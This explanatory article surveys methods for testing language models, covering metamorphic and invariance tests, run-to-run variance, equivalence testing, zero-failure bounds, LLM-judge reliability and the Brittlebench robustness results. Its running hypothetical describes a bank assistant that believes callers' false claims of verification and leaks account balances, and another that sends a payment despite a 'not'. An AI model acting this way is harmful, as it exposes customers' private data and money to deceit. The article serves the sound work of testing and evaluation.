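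They tried the method on commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Google's service misclassified 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three services failed between 90% and 100% of the time. BERT failed on 84.8% of these sentences, although it was 91.5% accurate on the held-back film reviews that contained a negation. All these systems are long out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that a model can be accurate on ordinary examples and still fail almost completely on one simple construction.

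In the first of two user studies, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service spent about five hours with CheckList. They thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many unknown bugs in a product they had already tested extensively. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many bugs they would have found in five hours without CheckList.

In the second study, eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. Six had no guidance, six had a list of abilities to test, and six had the list plus tools for making templates.

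| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the list. It raised the number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5, while the templates multiplied the number of examples by 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of six. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new rater reached nearly the same totals. They wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence that the other two types of test are useful.

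Researchers have since extended the approach beyond single sentences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies, including tests of long dialogues and of agents, which are models that act through tools. One benchmark for agents compares the final state of the world, because two agents may describe a booking differently and still book the same flight. Another framework adds an "inconclusive" verdict to pass and fail, because an agent's runs vary. Most of the research still tests single prompts or isolated outputs.

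### Testing without a known answer

Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether an output is correct. The oracle is often a label that a person has written for each input. The *oracle problem* is that many inputs have no label and there is no easy way to get one. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives two reasons why this problem is severe for language models. Failures can be rare enough that testers need millions of inputs, and one question may have several acceptable answers, so even the people writing labels may disagree.

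Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998, can find bugs without knowing the correct output, by checking how a program's outputs are related. For example, 4,729 and −4,729 must have the same square, so a program that gives different squares for them has a bug.

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule of this kind. Let $f$ be the system, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ two or more inputs, $\mathcal{R}_i$ a relation between the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ a relation between the outputs. The rule is

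$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big).$$

For a rewording, the input relation $\mathcal{R}_i$ is "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and the output relation $\mathcal{R}_o$ is "$f(x_1) = f(x_2)$". CheckList's invariance and directional tests both pair an input relation with an output relation. Its minimum functionality tests instead compare one output with a known answer.

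Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a tool that runs such tests automatically. One of their examples uses GPT-4o and the rule that extra spaces should not change an answer:

1. The source input is a sentence of information, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only this information and to write "unknown" if it can't answer.
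2. The tool transforms the source input by adding spaces at random. The result is the follow-up input.
3. GPT-4o receives both versions with the same prompt. It answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
4. The tool compares the two answers. They should be the same and they aren't, so it reports a violation.

We can't tell from the violation alone which answer is wrong. Here the right answer is "unknown", because the model was instructed to use only the given sentence, which doesn't include the fact that glaciers carve cirques. The extra spaces may have caused the wrong answer, or it may have been chance. Telling the two apart takes repeated samples and a statistical comparison.

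### Half a million tests

The same three researchers had already used the tool for a much larger study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). They went through 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The most common requirement was that the outputs be the same, followed by the requirement that they differ. They implemented 36 of the relations and tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, rating sentiment, naming the relation between two things in a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

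In 561,267 test runs, the models broke the metamorphic relations 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, and Hermes 2 had the highest at 21%. The rate varied more between tasks, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relations. It varied even more between metamorphic relations, from about 0% to 80%, so the average over all 36 depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

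A violation rate near zero may also mean that a relation is too easy to satisfy. Under one relation, if a first sentence implies a second, and the second implies a third, the model must not call the first and third contradictory. The models almost never broke it, but they could answer only "follows", "contradicts" or "neither", and both "follows" and "neither" satisfy it.

The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each source input was right. The shares are approximate.

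| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

In the top right cell, the model was wrong but consistent. The metamorphic tests missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers (27 of 37 percentage points), because a model that misunderstands a question often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way. In the bottom left cell, the source answer was right and the fault was probably in the follow-up, so a test with labels only on the source inputs would have missed it. Metamorphic tests are therefore more useful as an addition to labelled tests than as a replacement.

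### False alarms

A broken relation is a fault only if the relation should have held. To find out how often it should have, the researchers checked a sample of violations by hand. The results section reports that 62% were true positives, meaning real faults, and the other 38% were false alarms. The introduction gives a rate of around 60% but confusingly labels it a "true positive (FP) rate". The paper also gives two sample sizes, 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results.

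The models' true overall failure rate could be well above or below 11%, the product of 18% and 62%, because the researchers sampled three violations from every combination of model, task and relation. A relation with thousands of violations therefore counted no more than one with a handful, even though the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

False alarms are rare when testing the squares of numbers, because the tester can negate a number and compare the results exactly. With language, changing the input and comparing the results are both approximate. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which many people couldn't answer either. Hermes 2 performed the more complex transformations, such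 as paraphrasing, and the researchers did not formally validate its output.

Comparing the outputs also caused false alarms. For free text, the tool converts each answer into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. It counts answers as equivalent above a similarity of 0.8 and as different below 0.4. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because this method failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. In another task, a model could correctly call Charles II either the "son" or the "successor" of Charles I, but the tool counted a switch between the two as a fault.

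A rule can also be right for one task and wrong for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't change the answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may reasonably raise its sentiment score, although the label should stay "positive".

Running a test again removes only some of these errors. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Over the ten runs, 62% of them failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. The researchers conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but that seems too optimistic, since 38% of the reported failures occurred in half the runs or fewer. Among the violations they had checked by hand, false alarms caused by damaged inputs were the most repeatable, because a damaged input is just as unreadable in every run. Of these false alarms, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with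 21% of the real faults. A tester who keeps only the failures that always recur will therefore keep many false alarms and discard most of the real faults.

False alarms increase the measured shift, which can make the range of invariance look narrower than it is. Consistent mistakes don't change the rate, so the range stays wide.

### Choosing relations

Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch for a rise in the failure rate. Comparing rates works better than reading one as an absolute number, because a damaged question is equally damaged for the old model and the new one. Some false alarms remain. If the bank's new model writes "I can't tell from this" where the old one wrote "unknown", the failure rate may rise even though the new model is no less consistent.

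A tester with hundreds of candidate relations can use a program to choose among them. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, started from 240 relations and allowed combinations of up to four on one text. Their program searched for small groups of relations that changed many answers while sending and receiving little text. It tried random groups, kept the best, mixed and altered them, and repeated this many times. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing letters with similar-looking characters and words with synonyms that fit the context worked well for both sentiment rating and summarising.

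A search like this will also select relations that garble the text, since garbled text changes answers too. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiply the share of changed answers by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their illustration, a mild edit that changes 33% of answers and has a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a destructive edit that changes 68% and has a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This discount is sensible for garbled text but protects less well against an edit that inserts "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving every other word in place.

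Language models can also write the relations themselves. In one example from the survey by Zheng and colleagues, a method for a thermal-hydraulic safety program reproduced all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. But the survey reports that many model-written relations sound plausible and are wrong, and it recommends that experts review them. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model proposing that adding spaces at the end of a file in YAML, a text format often used for settings, should not change how a program reads the file. That is usually true, but in certain blocks of text the final spaces do change what the program reads, so the test flagged correct behaviour as an error. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repair the relation, it mostly fixed cases like the ones they had shown it.

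### Checking meaning automatically

Discarding damaged inputs before counting failures would help. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested a way to do this on four small classifiers, each with at most half a billion parameters. They sorted film reviews, news stories and reports from software users.

Their method first hides each word in turn to see which one matters most to the classifier's decision. A language model then removes that word or replaces it with a weaker one, so that "superb" might become "good". Two filters check the result. The first uses *entailment*: one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If $P(E \mid x, x')$ is the probability, according to a separate model, that the original text $x$ entails the altered text $x'$, the score is

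$$M(x, x') = \min\big(P(E \mid x, x'),\; P(E \mid x', x)\big).$$

Checking both directions matters because a text normally entails a shortened version of itself, but the shortened version may not entail the original. The second filter rejects unnatural wording by limiting the altered text's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, to about 1.35 times that of the original.

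Before filtering, one classifier changed its decision in 17.57% of cases when the researchers deleted the most important word from film reviews. Filtering reduced this to 1.71%, removing about nine in ten apparent failures.

Some of those were probably real failures, which the filtered rate leaves out. People judged a sample of the altered texts. They thought the original label still applied to 179 of the 189 texts that the entailment filter had accepted, and to 66 of the 108 it had rejected. So the filter is usually right when it accepts a text, but wrong more often than not when it rejects one.

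The filter can also accept a sentence whose meaning has changed. The minimum entailment score is only 0.08. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The pair scores 0.65 and passes both filters, yet a classifier could well be right to switch from positive to negative. Chen and Besenk set the thresholds based on how many failures remained at each level, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. They reduced the risk by using the same thresholds for every method.

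How a word was changed mattered more than which word was chosen. On average, 4.63% of the rewritten texts produced a failure that passed the filters when the method chose the most important word, and 3.91% when it chose a word at random. Rewriting with a language model gave 4.27%, against 1.48% for plain deletion. A bank with limited time would do better to improve its rewordings first.

### When the output should change

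Suppose a system gives the same output $c$ for every input. Then $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$ for every pair of inputs, and the system passes every sameness test. The bank's assistant with the broken balance lookup comes close to this, so adding more rewordings would never reveal the fault.

A model can be too invariant in a narrower way, by ignoring one kind of word. Suppose the bank lets its assistant make payments, and a tester inserts short words at random into requests, assuming that one extra word rarely matters. One insertion turns a request to send Anna £50 into a request *not* to send it. An assistant that overlooks the "not" and sends the money both times passes the test, while one that correctly withholds the second payment fails.

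CheckList found a real case of this in a version of BERT trained to answer questions about a passage. The model was told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, then asked who is *not* an actor. It answered "Mark", as if the "not" were missing, and it failed all the questions of this type. But the model failed only 11.6% of the tests with typing errors and 9.8% of those with an irrelevant sentence, so invariance tests alone would have made it look fairly dependable.

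The larger study by Cho and colleagues included a rule that adding a negation should change the output, and the three models broke it in 27% of tests. Some of those violations must be false alarms, because the tool negates both parts of a two-part task, such as a passage and a question, where possible, as well as each part alone. If "Mark is an actor. Who is an actor?" becomes "Mark is not an actor. Who is not an actor?", the answer should still be "Mark". The rule with the 80% failure rate was also directional. It requires a model that calls Anna the mother of Ben to name the opposite relation when the two names are swapped. The models often failed to do this, although a failure doesn't necessarily mean that they repeated their first answer.

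A directional test has to demand enough movement. CheckList's rule for "You are lame" fails a model only if its rating becomes more positive, so a model that ignores the insult passes. To catch excessive invariance, the tester needs a minimum effect. If $r(0)$ is the baseline rate of some conduct and $r(j)$ the rate after a change that should raise it, the rule is

$$r(j) - r(0) \ge \delta,$$

where the tester fixes $\delta$ in advance, just like the tolerance. In the bank's case, let the rate be how often the assistant states a balance when asked. The table gives invented results for three assistants.

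| Caller | Rule | Sound assistant | Broken lookup | Assistant that believes callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Baseline | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Unverified, request reworded | Rise of at most 3 points | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Unverified, claims to have passed the check | Rise of at most 3 points | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| Verified | Rise of at least 90 points | 97% | 0% | 97% |

All three assistants pass the rewording test. The test with a verified caller reveals the broken lookup, and the test with a false claim reveals the assistant that believes callers. The last two tests belong together because they show whether an assistant's behaviour depends on the fact that should change it or on a caller's claim of that fact.

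The bank can require a change of 90 points here because it knows exactly what a verified caller should get. In other cases, nobody knows how much the output should change. If a caller says they are very distressed about money, the assistant should probably mention sources of help more often, but any specific figure for the increase would be hard to defend. The tester can still require an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

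## When do two sets of responses count as the same behaviour?

A model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so a single leak after a rewording doesn't show that the rewording caused it. The tester has to measure how much the responses vary when nothing changes, then decide how much larger a difference must be to count as a change in behaviour.

### Variation between identical runs

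Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs under the same conditions. They tested three open models on 500 real software problems, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs each version of an agent once could therefore report a three-point improvement that is due to chance.

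Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, and one combination still solved anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% of the problems. Servers process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the most probable token can change when two are nearly tied. The agent then continues from different text, and small differences grow. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two set-ups that are identical until a first attempt at a coding task has failed. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks passed on the first attempt in one set-up and failed in the other.

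Refusals vary as well. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when only the random seed and temperature changed, four small models each gave both refusals and compliant responses to between 18% and 28% of prompts. These percentages depend on the number of responses collected per prompt. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, three responses will all agree about 86% of the time, but twenty will all agree only about 36% of the time. Each prompt's refusal rate is therefore more informative than a label of "stable" or "unstable".

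### Comparing whole sets of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for whether a change affects a model's answers at all. It needs no labels and no access to the model's internals:

1. Draw $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar pairs of answers are. Let $P_0$ be the similarities among the original answers, and $P_1$ the similarities between original and changed answers.
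3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. This is the effect size, $\omega$. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches a fixed maximum if they don't overlap.
4. Shuffle all $2k$ answers into two random groups and calculate $\omega$ again. Repeat this $B$ times and count the shuffles, $c$, that give a value at least as large as the real one.

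The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

The p-value estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the change had no effect on the answers. For example, if 19 of 999 shuffles give an $\omega$ at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.02. The effect size is hard to interpret without the p-value, because two small samples of answers to the same prompt will also differ somewhat.

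In their first case study, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as a doctor" or another role before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to make no difference and four others, such as a comedian and a child, to change the answers. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, while five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. With Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. Across all nine models, 18 of 72 results were significant at the 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce three or four. To limit false positives, they suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

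The second case study used patient records. Some changes to a record, such as a new name, shouldn't affect the medical recommendation, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. The researchers compared how often the test detected each kind of change. Phi-3 looked best if they accepted false alarms on 1% of the irrelevant changes, and Mistral-7B at 5%. In the third case study, they kept the prompt fixed and compared other models' answers with GPT-4's. Only two models differed significantly, but the researchers note that a non-significant result from their test doesn't mean that the outputs have the same distribution.

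This test checks for any change in meaning, so it is useful for finding changes nobody expected. It is less suitable once the tester has defined a behaviour. If a caller claims to be ten years old, the bank's assistant may refuse in simpler words, which raises $\omega$ without causing any leaks. If the assistant starts leaking in one conversation out of 50, the similarities may hardly change. The bank has to count leaks to find out whether they have become more common.

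### Percentage points and odds

The simplest way to compare two failure rates is to subtract one from the other. The *odds ratio* instead compares the odds of failure. If the rate goes from $r_0$ to $r_1$, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{r_1/(1-r_1)}{r_0/(1-r_0)}.$$

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.17. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because the first change is far larger relative to its starting point. Odds ratios suit their question of what influences misconduct. A factor that multiplies the odds of a rare behaviour by five matters even if the behaviour remains rare in the test, because the same factor may add many more failures where the behaviour is common.

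Percentage points are usually better for deciding whether to release a system. In 100,000 conversations, either of the two rises adds 4,000 leaks. A rise from 0.001% to 0.005% also multiplies the odds by about five, but it adds only four leaks. A bank may accept four more leaked balances, but a hospital needs a much smaller tolerance because it would not accept four more deaths.

A tolerance in percentage points can't be converted to an odds ratio, or the reverse, without the baseline rate. The bank's three points above a baseline of 1% correspond to an odds ratio of about 4.1. With a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would allow a failure rate of 80%. The odds ratio also has no finite value if the baseline sample contains no failures. Reporting both failure rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

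### Showing that a change is small

Suppose the tester finds 2 leaks in 200 ordinary conversations and 8 in 200 conversations that begin with long irrelevant text. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the measured rate rose fourfold, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the behaviour stayed the same. A test with fewer conversations would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating such a result as proof of invariance would favour small tests.

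The eight leaks also don't show that the assistant meets the bank's tolerance. They make up 4% of the conversations, which is exactly the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%, so the true rate could plausibly be twice what the bank allows.

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as the tolerance $\tau$ and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of $\tau$ or more and one to rule out a fall of $\tau$ or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the change that lies entirely between $-\tau$ and $+\tau$. The bank needs only the first test because it would welcome a fall in leaks.

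If the bank treats 4% as a fixed limit, it can work out the pass mark in advance. With 200 conversations, three is the largest number of leaks that rules out a true rate of 4% or more at the 5% level. An assistant with a true rate of 1% passes this test about 86% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% only about 15%, although both are within the limit. Running more conversations would raise both pass rates, but an assistant with a true rate of exactly 4% will fail at least 95% of the time however many the bank runs.

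With enough data, even a change small enough to count as the same behaviour can be statistically significant. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) fixed a tolerance of two percentage points before collecting about 60,000 scored responses. One scaffold, which makes a model alternate between reasoning and acting, lowered the average safety score of six models by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but within the tolerance. Some of the individual models may have changed by more than the average.

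An average over questions can hide changes too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong, and each was right on about half of these. The versions may well show the same behaviour under the definition of a range of invariance, because it concerns rates. A bank that cares which customers are exposed should also report how many individual results changed, and how many change when the same assistant runs twice.

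Such disagreements also determine how many questions an equivalence test needs. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which two versions disagree, and their true accuracy is the same, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{\tau^2}$$

questions. For Singh's two versions and a tolerance of two points, this is about 3,780. Singh gives 2,730, but that calculation allows for the chance of passing only one of the two tests, and 2,730 questions would give about a 60% chance of passing both. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical tolerance in advance.

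There is no formula for the tolerance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five percentage points because its groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the tests with three and seven points. Setting the tolerance by the gaps between models makes sense when choosing between them, but the bank should base its tolerance on the harm a leak does. It should also fix the tolerance before it sees any results, since a tester who chooses afterwards can always find one wide enough to pass.

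### No failures at all

If every conversation has the same failure rate $p$ and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the assistant leaks nothing in 300 conversations, the upper bound on its leak rate is therefore about 1%. The bank can't claim that the assistant never leaks, or even that it leaks less than once in 200 conversations.

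In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this bound to work out what existing safety tests can show. One widely used set of harmful requests has 520 prompts, so a result with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That is useful for a failure that happens 1% of the time. But a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that testing for rare, catastrophic failures soon takes an impractical number of prompts, so developers need other kinds of evidence.

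### When 1,000 conversations are worth 182

The same bound can be badly misleading if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the bank asks 100 questions in ten wordings each. If the assistant leaks in reply to one wording of a question, it is more likely to leak in reply to the other nine, so the 1,000 conversations contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains a correction that comes from survey statistics. Let $\rho$ be the *within-question correlation*, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. If there are $N$ responses in all and $m$ per question, the effective sample size is

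$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the bank's 1,000 conversations are equivalent to $1{,}000/5.5$, or about 182, independent trials. They would be equivalent to the full 1,000 if $\rho$ were 0, and to only 100 if $\rho$ were 1. Adding wordings barely helps, and a larger gain requires more questions, because at $\rho = 0.5$ no number of wordings could make the 100 questions equivalent to more than 200 independent trials.

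Correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, this correlation was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, the study's 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

The correction is only approximate for a test with no failures. Treating the bank's 1,000 conversations as independent would give an upper bound of 0.3%, while putting the corrected sample size of 182 into the formula would give about 1.6%. Kaur advises against this second calculation and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which gives each question its own failure rate. With $\rho = 0.5$, that model gives a bound of about 1.0%, more than three times the bound for independent trials.

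Repeated questions do less harm when the bank is used to compare two conditions. If both conditions use the same 100 questions, a question that is hard in both cancels out of the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's repeated answers. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the noise in repeated answers was usually larger. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it.

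Testers must also say what they count as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages to try to trick the assistant, choosing each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. Kaur also discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that failed on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only how many prompts failed, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

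### When the judge moves

All these calculations take the judge's verdicts as correct. Suppose the judge misses a share $u$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $v$ of acceptable responses. If the true failure rate is $r$, the measured rate is

$$q = (1-u)\,r + v\,(1-r).$$

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms matter more than its misses. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. The model missed 0.1% of the points that were present and wrongly accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. If a judge detected failures with these error rates, it would report a failure rate of about 11% for an assistant that failed 1% of the time.

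A constant error rate would affect every condition in much the same way, but the error rate may change when the assistant's responses change. Suppose the bank's judge misses no leaks but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable English replies and 5% of acceptable Polish ones. If the assistant leaks in 1% of conversations in both languages, the measured leak rate will be about 2% in English and about 6% in Polish, and the bank will wrongly conclude that Polish is outside the range.

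Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instructions, and repeated one version unchanged to measure ordinary variation. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond that variation when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Reducing the coherence ratings to "high" and "low" cut the drop to 7.4 points, so a yes-or-no question is safer.

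Agreement scores can make a judge look more stable than it is. If a judge flags a response with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, rewording reduces expected agreement by $(p-q)^2$. A rewording that raises this probability from 1% to 6% for every response lowers agreement by only 0.25 percentage points but raises the measured failure rate by five. Random variation in the verdicts also brings $p$ and $q$ closer together. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one judge through an agent scaffold, its coherence ratings matched its earlier ones less often, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

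Some safety judges have the same weakness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy and had three people confirm that each rewrite kept its meaning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond ordinary variation. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no change beyond ordinary variation. The researchers say that judges react about as strongly to these rewrites as to real changes in strictness, but their figures don't support this, because switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts.

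A judge can also respond too little to a change that should alter its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion that a judge was supposed to apply to medical conversations. The judge should have reversed its verdicts too, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Sameness tests miss this fault in judges as well as in assistants, so the bank should also test its judge with clear leaks and clear refusals.

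Replacing the judge can change the results even if its instructions stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. Even a plain scoring rule can have a large effect. Singh found that changing how answers were extracted raised one model's accuracy from 23% to 57% on identical output.

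The bank should therefore store its responses and use one version of the judge, with fixed instructions, for every condition. If it replaces the judge, it should score the old responses again. People should also check a random sample from each condition without knowing which condition a response came from. The sample must include responses that the judge passed, because checking only flagged responses would not find the leaks that the judge missed.

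## How much do results change when only the wording changes?

Most studies of rewording measure how often a model answers test questions correctly, because a right answer is easier to score than a refusal or a leak. Some of the most worrying results come from Brittlebench, a tool Romanou and colleagues built at Meta to alter questions in existing benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by up to about 21 percentage points, and a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. A year earlier, Hua, Tang and colleagues had argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Rigid scoring probably explains some of the most dramatic results, but it doesn't explain the losses from typing errors or the many individual answers that change with the wording.

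### Brittlebench

Brittlebench has 15 perturbations in four families. Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question itself. The default settings are harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of a typing error, slightly higher than the strongest level in Wan and Wang's tests.

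Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 series. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (which test knowledge and science), MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. The models also had to write code for HumanEval and solve school mathematics problems for GSM8K.

The table gives the drop in multiple-choice accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging perturbation of each family. Each figure is an average over the six benchmarks.

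| Family | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The drop of about 21 points came from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the test, whose score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Ordinary paraphrases barely affected any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may handle natural rewording well, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

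GPT-5 might have lost less at its normal settings, because it ran with minimal reasoning, which many evaluators choose to save computation. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

With a tolerance of three percentage points, like the bank's, Claude's range of invariance includes 12 of the 15 perturbations. The exceptions are typing errors, missing small words and runs of extra spaces. GPT-5's range includes only the three kinds of padding, which Claude's also includes, so Claude is more invariant and the comparison doesn't require weighting the perturbations. But these ranges are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the drop under padding ran from 0.2 to 4.8 points for Claude and from 0 to 10.9 points for GPT-5.

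GPT-5's score fell 3.7 points with spaces around punctuation, 3.8 with merged words, 4.0 with a persona and 4.1 with an emotional phrase. It would be a coincidence if such different changes each lowered the score by about the same amount. The drops could have a single cause, such as a difference between the baseline run and the later runs, but checking this would require repeating the baseline.

Perturbing a prompt more usually lowers accuracy further, though not always steadily. Accuracy fell fairly smoothly as typing errors increased in prompts for two of the larger open models, while extra spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects. In a case study of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of perturbations lowered accuracy by about 45 points, and the result depended on the order in which they were applied.

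### Hard questions and unlucky wordings

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because of how it is worded, and accuracy doesn't show which. Suppose two models each answer two questions, with four wordings of each question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 right | 0 of 4 right | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
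| Model B | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Model A knows one answer and not the other, however the tester asks. Model B's success depends entirely on the wording.

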